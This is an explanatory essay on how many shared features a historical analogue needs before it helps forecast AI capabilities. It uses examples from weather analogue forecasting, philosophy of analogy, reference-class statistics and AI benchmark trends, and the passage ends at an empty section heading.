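# How many matching features make a historical analogue informative for forecasting AI capabilities

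## What does it mean to forecast an AI system from a historical analogue?

Forecasting from a historical analogue means predicting the outcome of a new case from the known outcome of a similar past one. Meteorologists do this when they search old records for a day that resembles today and base their forecast on the weather that followed. AI forecasters do something similar when they predict a new model's capabilities from its predecessor, a competitor's model, or the history of another technology.

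The new system is the target. An analogue is a past case whose outcome the forecaster already knows. Features are properties that the forecaster can learn before the outcome, such as the developer, the release date or the training compute. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It grows with the size of the model and the quantity of data, so it roughly measures the whole training effort. The record is the set of past cases that a forecaster can search for analogues.

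A historical analogue is informative if it lowers the expected forecast error below that of a baseline, the forecast that would have been made without it. Resemblance to the target does not guarantee this. The expected error is an average over many targets, so one accurate forecast is not enough to show that an analogue is informative. The simplest baseline is persistence, which assumes that nothing will change. Even persistence can be hard to beat. *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels* (2014) mentions an ocean application in which regressions on past values did worse than persistence. In AI, where scores keep rising, a forecast that continues the trend is a more demanding baseline.

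### Three distances

The nearest analogue is usually a predecessor in the same model family, meaning models from one developer that share an architecture, data or training method. Even this match can be loose, because much of a model's ability comes from post-training. In post-training, a developer refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% within 2025, and that such gains came largely without bigger training runs. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ greatly in ability. A successor can also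 be worse than its predecessor in some ways. The blogger Zvi, an experienced user, wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness, though this is only one person's impression.

Another developer's model is a more distant analogue. It may date from the same months and have been trained at a similar scale, but its data and post-training are largely unknown to outsiders. It is still a good guide for some questions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack and seemed about as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly less so. A forecast of GPT-5.5's cyberattack ability based on Mythos would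 therefore have been close.

The most distant analogues are other technologies and past events. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, asks how quickly AI systems might pass from safe to potentially dangerous capabilities. It proposes looking at how long it took language models to get from basic text to multi-step deception, nuclear technology to find military uses, and the gene-editing method CRISPR to get from the laboratory to widespread use. The chapter suggests that together such cases might point to two to five years, but it offers this as an illustration and does not test it. Nuclear technology and CRISPR have no training compute or benchmark scores, so whatever they share with a language model must be more abstract, such as having both civilian and harmful uses.

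### Three uses of an analogue

A forecaster who has found an analogue can copy its outcome, copy the change that followed it, or use it with other cases to fit a relation. An invented example shows how much the resulting forecasts can differ.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Suppose a developer's current model scores 55 out of 100 on a benchmark, and a forecaster wants to predict its successor's score. The forecaster has records of four upgrades by other developers, which raised scores from 30 to 50, 35 to 52, 40 to 54 and 45 to 56. The upgrade that started at 45 is the closest match. The developer's own recent models have each gained 8 points, which gives a baseline forecast of 63.

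| Forecast | Calculation | Predicted score | Error if the model scores 61 | Error if the model scores 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trend | 55 + 8 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy the outcome | 56 | 56 | 5 | 9 |
| Copy the change | 55 + 11 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Fit a relation | 56 + 0.4 × 10 | 60 | 1 | 5 |

The 0.4 in the last row comes from the four past upgrades, where each extra 5 points at the start went with 2 extra points at the end. Only the fitted line beats the baseline if the successor scores 61, and only copying the change beats it if the successor scores 65.

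All three methods are versions of one formula. In *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020) study methods that start with the analogues' average outcome and add a slope S times the target's starting point minus the analogues' average starting point. The forecast copies the analogues' average outcome when S is 0 and their average change when S is 1. A regression instead estimates S from the analogues.

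To a first approximation, the forecast error has two parts. The first comes from the mismatch in starting scores. For a copied outcome, it equals the mismatch multiplied by the slope, which measures how strongly the outcome depends on the starting score. In the example, the analogue started 10 points too low. If the right slope is 0.4, this mismatch puts the forecast 4 points too low when the outcome is copied and 6 points too high when the change is copied. The second part comes from the difference between the process that drove the analogue and the process that drives the target. It is the same for all three methods: 1 point if the model scores 61 and 5 points if it scores 65. In the second case, copying the change does well only because its two errors nearly cancel. A closer match in starting score would reduce the first part but not the second.

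The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes such a change, reported in an investigation of Anthropic's internal research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A forecaster who expected the same gain as in an equally long period before that date would have predicted only about half of the later gain.

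For short-range forecasts from a dense record, Platzer and colleagues find that regression has the smallest errors and copying the outcome has the largest. However, regression needs more analogues, at least as many as there are dimensions in the description of a case. Copying outcomes is particularly limiting in AI because, unlike copying the change, it cannot predict that a new model will set a record. An average of past scores can never exceed the highest of them.

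The best-known fitted relation in AI is the scaling law, an empirical curve that links a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit one of the form C = k log F + b, where C is a capability score computed from many benchmarks, F is training compute, k is the return to extra compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k within families of models that share a training recipe, and get an average of 0.168 across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. At that rate, ten times the compute raises C by about 0.39, roughly two thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But k was 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, each estimated from four models. A forecaster who applied the LLaMA 2 slope to LLaMA 3.1 would have overestimated the return to compute by about two thirds.

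### What the forecast is about

The same analogue can serve one forecast and fail another, so it matters which outcome the forecaster has in mind. The broadest is a general index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, turns a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number by the method of Ho and colleagues. The method assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

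where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores together. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which means that only differences between models carry information. Because new results change the fit, even an old model's score can shift a little, and a forecaster should take analogue and target from the same edition. The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and that line is a ready baseline for the next frontier model.

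A time horizon expresses a model's capability as a task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines the 50% horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run by itself. Success also varies a good deal among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

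The outcome of a historical analogue is sometimes very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores also often depend heavily on details of the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, keeps track of earlier steps and manages the exchange between the model and its environment during a test. Two models tested in different harnesses may therefore differ in score for reasons that have little to do with the models.

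Two models with the same score on a general capability index can still perform differently on a particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that, on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, their index predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A rival's model with the same index value could therefore be a fair analogue for overall capability but a poor one for programming.

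The general ECI may contain hardly any evidence about a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. The general ECI can be even less informative about specialised models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A specialised model can have a low general ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

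Forecasts of a narrow capability can also be badly wrong when they are based on a long series of earlier models. One such capability is solving problems without writing out the intermediate reasoning, which matters for safety because overseers can read written reasoning. *Think Fast* used models from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast when the 50% horizon for such tasks would pass 7 minutes, and its median forecast was 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, estimates that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated the tests, but even the bottom of the team's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

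The opposite error is to assume that progress on tasks a computer can check will extend to tasks that need judgement. In November 2026 METR released an updated time-horizon chart together with more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. An earlier model's progress on coding would have been a poor guide to that result.

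### What the answer turns on

How many features an analogue must share with its target depends partly on whether those features are relevant and independent. A feature is relevant if the forecast outcome depends on it, and matches on irrelevant features don't improve the forecast. A feature is independent if a forecaster can't predict it from the others. For example, if a model's developer and release date already allow a good guess at its training compute, then also matching on compute adds little. Each independent feature that a forecaster insists on matching makes a suitable past case harder to find.

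The size of the record therefore limits how much matching is possible. The record's range also matters, because the target may lie outside it. In the invented example, the current model's score of 55 was higher than the starting score of every past upgrade, so the fitted line had to extend 10 points beyond its last case. Forecasters of frontier models often face this problem because developers build those models to exceed what came before.

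## Why is it not enough to count shared features?

The simplest way to judge an analogue is to count the features it shares with the target. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed such a rule. According to Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Mill thought that if two things agree in 9 out of 10 known properties, the probability that they agree in any further one is 0.9. His only condition was that we know both things well, because a small sample of their properties would be a poor guide to the rest.

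The score depends on how the forecaster divides up the features. Suppose a new model matches its predecessor on nine features and differs on a tenth, the training method. Mill's rule gives 9 out of 10, or 0.9. If the forecaster splits "training method" into five items, such as the type of reward and the source of the practice problems, and the models differ on all five, the rule gives 9 out of 14, or 0.64, even though the models haven't changed. Bartha adds that the known features are hardly a random sample, since people who favor an analogy tend to list similarities and critics tend to list differences.

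### The ugly duckling theorem

A complete list of features makes the problem worse, as the ugly duckling theorem shows. Satosi Watanabe derived the theorem in 1969, and it is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story. On a complete list, the ugly duckling has as much in common with any other duckling as two ordinary ducklings have with each other.

A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an object, such as "is a language model". Each predicate picks out the set of objects it is true of. The theorem treats two predicates as one if they pick out the same set, and it assumes that every set of objects counts as a predicate. With n objects there are 2^n sets, because each object can be in or out. A set that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such sets. Any two objects therefore share 2^(n−2) predicates.

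Take GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind that plays the board game Go. With three objects there are eight predicates:

| Predicate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an AI system | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a language model | yes | yes | no |
| Comes from OpenAI or DeepMind | yes | no | yes |
| Comes from a developer other than OpenAI | no | yes | yes |
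| Comes from OpenAI | yes | no | no |
| Comes from Anthropic | no | yes | no |
| Comes from DeepMind | no | no | yes |
| Is a bicycle | no | no | no |

GPT-5 and Claude share two predicates, "is an AI system" and "is a language model". But GPT-5 and AlphaGo also share two, and so do Claude and AlphaGo. By this count, AlphaGo, which plays Go, is as good an analogue for GPT-5 as Claude is.

A forecaster can reasonably strike out features that look contrived, such as "comes from OpenAI or DeepMind", and keep only basic ones, but the theorem doesn't determine which features should count. A second version of the theorem starts from a list of basic yes-or-no features and adds every feature that logic can build out of them. Any two objects that differ on at least one listed feature then agree on exactly half of the enlarged list. Quine (1969) made the same point more briefly: if similarity means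 sharing many properties, we still have to decide what counts as a property.

Some philosophers reply that only certain sets correspond to genuine properties. If they are right, the theorem doesn't apply, but a forecaster would still need to know which genuine properties are relevant to AI capabilities. The color of a developer's logo, for example, is presumably a genuine property, but it has no bearing on benchmark scores.

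### Which features are relevant?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached the same count of 2^(n−2) in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He argued that weighting shared properties by importance does not solve the problem, because importance changes with the person and the purpose. At an airport, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator may notice their shape and color, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about their destination.

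Forecasters at least know the purpose of their comparison, which is to predict a particular outcome. But for each new outcome, they have to reassess which features are relevant.

Goodman also denied that similarity can explain how we predict. If several data points lie on a straight line, they also lie on countless curves, and any next point will continue one of them. So the future will always resemble the past in some way. For example, one forecaster may expect the top ECI score to keep rising at its recent rate, and another may expect an S-shaped curve that is about to flatten. Both can fit the same past scores. Goodman made a similar point with his invented word "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions for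 the next one. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

Another of Goodman's examples applies to reference classes, groups of past cases whose outcomes supply a base rate. He imagines three discs: one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two have a color in common, but no color is common to all three. A forecaster could mistakenly build a reference class of AI models this way. If A and B come from the same developer, B and C used the same training compute, and C and A came out in the same month, each pair looks well matched, but the three together may have nothing in common that would explain a shared outcome.

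John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that known differences among past cases, which he called the negative analogy, can strengthen a generalization by ruling out resemblances that might otherwise explain the result. He held that one new case that does this can add more support than many that repeat the old ones. Suppose one developer has made five upgrades, each using ten times the compute of the last, and each raised scores by about 10 points. The cause could be the compute or something peculiar to the developer. A forecaster would learn more from a similar gain at a second developer, after a similar increase in compute, than from a sixth upgrade at the first.

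Mary Hesse went further in 1966. According to Bartha, she required that the shared features be causally related to the predicted feature in the past case, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same relation could hold in the new case. She also required that the new case not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the past case. Unlike a match on version number, a match on training compute can pass the causal test, since more compute tends to raise capability within a model family.

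Hesse's conditions exclude some good analogies, such as Benjamin Franklin's between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that the two shared, including a crooked path and the power to melt metals. He knew that points attracted the fluid and suggested that they would also attract lightning. He was right, although he had no causal account linking the twelve properties to this one. Bartha treats this as a case where strong correlation substituted for a known cause. Franklin did not rely on the analogy alone, though, and asked for an experiment.

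Bartha's account has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the past case between the shared features and the outcome. This connection shows which features are critical. The second, potential for generalization, requires a reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, and it rules out targets known to lack a critical feature.

To apply this to a forecast from training compute, a forecaster would first ask how compute raised the analogue's score. If the evidence comes from models that shared a training recipe and took a test with room for improvement, both features are critical, and the forecaster would check whether the target has them too. If the target's test is nearly saturated, ten other matching features won't restore the connection between compute and score. Bartha's defense of these conditions is meant to show only that a conclusion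 deserves to be taken seriously. It gives no probability, so an analogue can meet both conditions and still fail to beat the baseline forecast.

### When a few features are enough

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), looked for conditions under which an analogy is certain to hold. In their example, Bob and John both own 1982 Ford Mustangs with the same design and engine. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is probably worth about the same, but if John's car is red, we can't infer the color of Bob's. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the first is good.

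The difference lies in what we already know about cars. Make, model, design, engine, condition and year fix a car's value, but they do not fix its color. Davies and Russell call this relation determination. Let F(x) be the list of features of a case x, and G(x) its outcome. F determines G if, for any two cases x and y,

F(x) = F(y) implies G(x) = G(y).

If such a rule is true, a match on the listed features is enough and further matches add nothing. The analogue is still needed because the rule doesn't give the price of any car, so someone has to find out what John's car is worth. A forecaster could likewise know what a capability depends on without knowing what level it will reach.

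Two tests of a finished AI model will give the same score, apart from random variation, if they use the same weights, settings, harness and tasks. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Together, these four features come close to determining the score. If a developer sells one model under two names, a test result for the first also applies to the second.

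A new model has new weights, and the forecaster has to predict its score from features known before the test. If every detail of training matched an earlier model's, the developer would have built nearly the same model again. Forecasting a model that differs from earlier ones therefore requires a weaker rule, that models which share a few features usually have similar outcomes. Davies proposed a statistical counterpart of determination, called uniformity, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988). Davies and Russell had already noted, in a discussion of planning and design, that rules requiring an exact match are too specific to be of much use, and that more abstract descriptions of a problem might avoid this. "Training compute" is one such abstract description, since very different training runs can have the same total.

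### Why correlated matches count once

A calculation with odds shows how much independence matters. Suppose we want to know whether an outcome will carry over, such as whether a successor will gain about as many points as the analogue did. The odds are the probability that it will divided by the probability that it won't. Each match multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how often the match occurs when the outcome carries over divided by how often it occurs when the outcome doesn't. An irrelevant match is equally common in both cases, so its factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. A match that always occurs when the outcome carries over, and half the time when it doesn't, has a factor of 2.

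If ten independent matches each double the odds, together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. A forecaster who started with odds of 1 to 100 would end with odds of about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

Now suppose that eight of the ten matches occur because both models were built from the same base model, meaning the model before post-training. They must then share its architecture, size, vocabulary, text data, languages, knowledge cut-off, early training compute and early training hardware. Anyone who knew about the shared base model could have predicted all eight matches, so together they count as one. Adding the two other matches makes three, and the factor is 2^3, or 8. Odds of 1 to 100 become 8 to 100, a probability of only 7%.

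The algebra is in *A Treatise on Probability*. If a generalization has an initial probability p, and the evidence is certain if it is true and has probability q if it is false, then its new probability is

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

This is the same as multiplying the odds by 1/q. For ten independent matches, q is one half to the tenth power, or 1/1,024. When eight of them follow from one cause, q is 1/8. Keynes was writing about repeated instances of a generalization rather than matched features, but the calculation is the same. He proved that another instance adds support only if the earlier ones hadn't already made it certain. He wrote that repetition can lead toward certainty only if the instances are "not inferrible one from another".

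Features are often correlated even when one doesn't strictly imply another. Suppose that, once the first of the eight matches is known, each of the other seven has a 90% chance of occurring even if the outcome doesn't carry over. Together, the seven multiply the odds by 1/0.9^7, or about 2.1, which is roughly the effect of one independent match. The total factor is then about 17 instead of 8. Benchmark scores need the same caution, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

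### How one mismatch can outweigh many matches

Goodman describes three glasses, the first two filled with colorless liquids and the third with a bright red one. The first two look most alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. To a thirsty person, the first and third are alike, and the difference between the first and second matters more than any resemblance between them.

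A new training method can play the same role in AI. In the earlier example of two models with a common base model and ten matching features, the developer might have trained only the successor to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced this kind of training with its o1 model in 2024. If a change this large occurs in 2% of the cases where the outcome carries over and in 50% of the cases where it doesn't, the mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. The ten matches had multiplied them by 8, so the combined factor is 0.32. A forecaster who started at even odds would have reached 89% on the matches alone. With the mismatch included, the probability is 24%, which is lower than the 50% the forecaster started with.

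The percentages are invented, and ten truly independent matches would have outweighed this mismatch, with a combined factor of about 41. But if an outcome can never carry over from one training method to another, the factor for the mismatch is zero and no number of matches can make up for it. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 suggest that training methods can matter a great deal. They matter more for some outcomes than for others. Training in long reasoning should affect a forecast of mathematical ability much more than a forecast of how many facts a model can recall.

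A match can also count against a forecast. Bartha discusses an argument that, because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is probably colder than ancient Mars was, so it resembles Antarctica more closely. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so the argument is better for ancient Mars. Similarly, if an earlier model did well despite a small post-training budget, a successor with an equally small budget is the closer match, but one with a larger budget is more likely to do well.

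### Can experts supply the list of relevant features?

Relying on experts to judge which features matter is a sensible alternative to counting, but experts can disagree, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson did over whether past economic revolutions were a good guide to AI. The philosopher John Norton's view of analogy gives some support to relying on experts. He argues that no general rule makes analogies work, and that each one depends on particular facts about the systems involved. Bartha objects that those facts are often unclear, and that Norton's view then leaves no useful way to evaluate the analogy. Bartha's own conditions have a similar problem, since *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, a later paper, finds that such criteria still depend on ambiguous concepts such as "relevant" and "critical".

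Bartha argues that a determination rule is at least as hard to justify as the original analogy. His example is medicine, where researchers test drugs on animals without knowing all the attributes that affect the result. One purpose of the tests is to catch reactions that no theory predicted.

With few past cases, an expert's list of features may never be tested, and a long list is much less likely to be tested than a short one, even though it looks more careful. A determination rule fails when two cases agree on every listed feature but have different outcomes. Eight cases form 28 pairs. If the expert lists ten independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all cases, a given pair agrees on all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The expected number of pairs that could expose a mistake is then 28/1,024, or about 0.03. With three such features, it is 28/8, or 3.5.

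Hindsight is another problem. Suppose there were five past upgrades, some of which brought large gains, and 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features that were each present or absent at random. Each feature has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the five outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 72%. An expert who searches the record for an explanation will therefore probably find one even if none of the features matters.

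Experts can avoid this problem by naming the relevant features and making their forecasts before the outcomes are known. Even then, a handful of cases is little evidence. Someone who guesses at random between two equally likely outcomes has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right. Scoring each forecast on many benchmarks doesn't help much, because one model's results are correlated and don't amount to many separate cases.

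Controlled experiments offer a better check. Bartha cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that a single careful experiment can sometimes justify a generalization, if the experimenter controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. A developer can train two small models that differ in one feature and compare their scores. The comparison gives direct evidence of whether the feature matters, without requiring a long history of frontier models.

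However, predicting how a frontier model will behave from small models is itself reasoning by analogy. Drug researchers take such steps gradually. In the 1930s the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound similar in structure to morphine, made mice's tails curve in a way previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it did. A developer can similarly repeat an experiment at several model sizes to see whether the effect holds, but this doesn't establish how strong the effect will be in the next generation. Compute was clearly a relevant feature for Meta's LLaMA models, for example, but the estimated return to it was much lower for LLaMA 3.1 than for LLaMA 2.

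## How many features can be matched before the record runs out of analogues?

Once a forecaster knows which features are relevant, they need to find past cases that match the target on them. In *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues* (1969), Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily Northern Hemisphere weather maps, about 3,650 in all, for pairs of days with nearly the same weather. Each map described the atmosphere at three levels on a grid of about a thousand points. He compared each map only with maps from around the same time of year in other years. He found many mediocre matches but no good ones.

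Lorenz wanted to measure how quickly small differences in the weather grow. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, an MIT thesis, explains that computer models dealt explicitly with only the larger motions of the atmosphere, so an experiment on such a model might reveal more about the model than about the weather. Two real days that began almost identically would have given a direct answer, but Lorenz found none. In the closest pairs he found, the difference took about eight days to double, and he had to extrapolate to estimate that a truly small difference would double in about two and a half days. A search always returns a best match, but in a short record that match can be poor enough to mislead.

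Van den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, calculated how long the record would have to be, given the closeness of the best match and the number of spatial degrees of freedom, meaning how many independent quantities it takes to describe a map. Meteorologists would need about 10^30 years of data to find two maps of an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere that agree to within measurement error. With 10 to 100 years of data, he concluded, they can expect good matches only over small areas or in two or three degrees of freedom.

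A number like 10^30 can come from only 30 features. If the features were independent and a random past map matched today's on each one time in ten, only one past map in 10^30 would match on all of them.

### Why a closer match needs a much longer record

Imagine that a single feature places every case somewhere on a line, and that we cut the line into ten equal segments. A random case has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the target's segment. With two independent features, the line becomes a square with 100 cells and the chance falls to 1 in 100. With three, it becomes a cube with 1,000 cells. If e is the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match, and D is the number of independent dimensions, then

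chance of a match ∝ e^D.

When one case in 1,000 matches, a forecaster needs about 1,000 cases to expect one match. The necessary record therefore grows in proportion to e^(−D), where e is the tolerance and D is the number of dimensions. Halving the tolerance multiplies the necessary record by 2^D, which is 8 for three dimensions and 1,024 for ten. These are averages, and an unusual target can need a far longer record than a typical one.

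D is often much smaller than the number of measured variables. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) showed this in *The prediction of future from the past* with a simplified model of the atmosphere, in which each variable stands for the weather at one point on a circle of latitude and influences its neighbors. They ran the model with 20 variables and again with 21. Each time they picked 1,000 reference states and counted how many of up to 10 million other states came close to them. They estimated D from how quickly the number of matches fell as they tightened the tolerance.

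The system with 21 variables had an effective dimension of 3.1, and the system with 20 variables had one of 6.6. The simulation produced matches to within a ten-thousandth of the full range for the 21-variable system, but even 10 million states gave no matches much closer than a hundredth for the 20-variable system. Cecconi and colleagues chose the settings to produce this reversal, and extra variables normally raise the dimension. But the experiment shows that a list of 21 features can be easier to match than a list of 20 if the 21 move together so closely that about three numbers determine all of them.

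Meteorologists also estimate effective dimensions from correlations. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) treats the result as one of a weather field's basic properties, since it helps to determine, for example, how many stations are needed to represent the field. A common formula for N features on the same scale is

N² / (sum of all squared correlations),

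where the sum runs over every ordered pair of features and includes each feature's correlation of 1 with itself. Ten uncorrelated features give 100/10, or 10. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 100/32.5, or about 3. It captures only straight-line relations, so it need not agree with the exponent that Cecconi and colleagues measured.

Cecconi and colleagues argue that the shortage of analogues does not depend on chaos, the rapid growth of small differences seen in the weather. A row of pendulums that swing at unrelated frequencies is perfectly regular, yet the time until they all return near their starting positions grows exponentially with their number. A forecaster might therefore not find close analogues even if AI progress were smooth and orderly.

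### How many features can AI forecasters match?

The same reasoning works for categories such as the developer. Suppose a random past case matches the target on each independent feature with probability p. It then matches on k features with probability p^k, and a record of M cases is expected to hold M × p^k full matches. Setting this number to 1 and solving for k gives the largest number of features for which a forecaster can expect one full match:

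k = ln M / ln(1/p).

| Cases in the record (M) | Features if p = 1/2 | Features if p = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 11.6 | 3.5 |

A yes-or-no feature that half of all models share has a p of 1/2. A feature with ten equally common values, such as the developer when ten developers have each released the same number of models, has a p of 1/10. A record ten times larger allows matching on 3.3 more features with a p of 1/2, but only one more with a p of 1/10.

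For forecasts of frontier models, the top row may be the most realistic. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, and the number has grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would pass this threshold by the end of 2028, so a record of 300 is close to the top of that range. A record of 3,000 would have to include thousands of older or smaller systems, most of which would not match a frontier model on training compute.

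The table is also optimistic in two ways. First, when one match is expected, the chance of finding none is about 37%. For a 95% chance of at least one, a forecaster needs three expected matches, which lowers the limits for 30 cases to 3.3 common features or a single rare one. Second, the formula treats the cases as independent. If several of the 30 models share a base model or a training recipe, they may amount to only 12 independent cases, and the limits in the top row fall to 3.6 and 1.1.

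In practice p differs from feature to feature, so a forecaster multiplies the separate probabilities. Suppose that, among past frontier models, one in ten comes from the target's developer, one in three came out within the past year, one in four used a similar amount of compute, half had the same type of post-training, and half make their weights public, as the target will. If these features are independent, one model in 480 matches on all five, and the expected number of matches in a record of 30 models is about 0.06. Dropping the developer requirement raises the expected number to about 0.6, and dropping the public-weights requirement as well raises it to 1.25.

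Matching the developer therefore rules out as many cases as matching 3.3 even-chance features. It may still be worthwhile if the outcome depends heavily on the developer. Correlations between features reduce the loss, so a forecaster who has already matched the release date will lose fewer cases by also matching compute than the calculation suggests.

### Close matches or many cases?

Requiring more matching features leaves cases that are more like the target, but fewer of them to average. This tradeoff is part of what philosophers call the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which one we use. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available.

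His advice doesn't always pick out one class. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a new model will gain at least 10 points on a benchmark. Three of the developer's four past upgrades gained that much. Across all developers, eight past upgrades, like the new one, used ten times the compute of the previous model, and two of them gained at least 10 points. Only one past upgrade belongs to both groups, which is too few for reliable statistics. Neither group contains the other, so the forecaster is left with two estimates, 75% based on the developer and 25% based on compute.

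Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every interpretation of probability that gives real guidance has a version of this problem, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. He proposed that probability is always conditional. On this view, a probability of 75% given the developer doesn't conflict with one of 25% given the increase in compute, because no probability holds without a condition. Hájek conceded that someone who has to act must still decide which conditional probability to use. Forecasters face this choice when they argue about which class fits AI.

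Standard errors can make the choice of how many features to match less arbitrary. If the true rate is 50%, a base rate from 16 cases has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Matching on one more feature that half the cases share leaves about 8 cases and a standard error of 18 points, and matching on a second such feature leaves about 4 cases and 25 points. An extra feature is worth matching only if the closer resemblance reduces error by more than the smaller sample increases it.

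For numerical outcomes, statisticians have worked out the best possible compromise. In nearest-neighbor regression, a forecaster averages the outcomes of the K past cases closest to the target. Chance variation in those outcomes contributes a squared error proportional to 1/K. The K nearest of M cases lie within a distance proportional to (K/M)^(1/D), so the mismatch contributes a squared error proportional to (K/M)^(2/D). A larger K reduces the first source of error and increases the second. The total is smallest when K grows in proportion to M^(2/(2+D)), and it then falls in proportion to

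M^(−2/(2+D)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that no method can improve on this rate in general if we know only that a small change in the features leads to a proportionately small change in the expected outcome. Halving the squared error takes 2^(1+D/2) times as many cases, which is 4 times as many for two dimensions, about 11 for five, and 64 for ten. A forecaster with 30 cases would thus need 120 in two dimensions and 1,920 in ten.

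The calculation leaves out the randomness in the target's own outcome, which no amount of past data can remove. It also shows that adding an irrelevant feature to the distance measure does harm, because it raises D without making the nearest cases better guides to the outcome.

### Can one case provide many checks?

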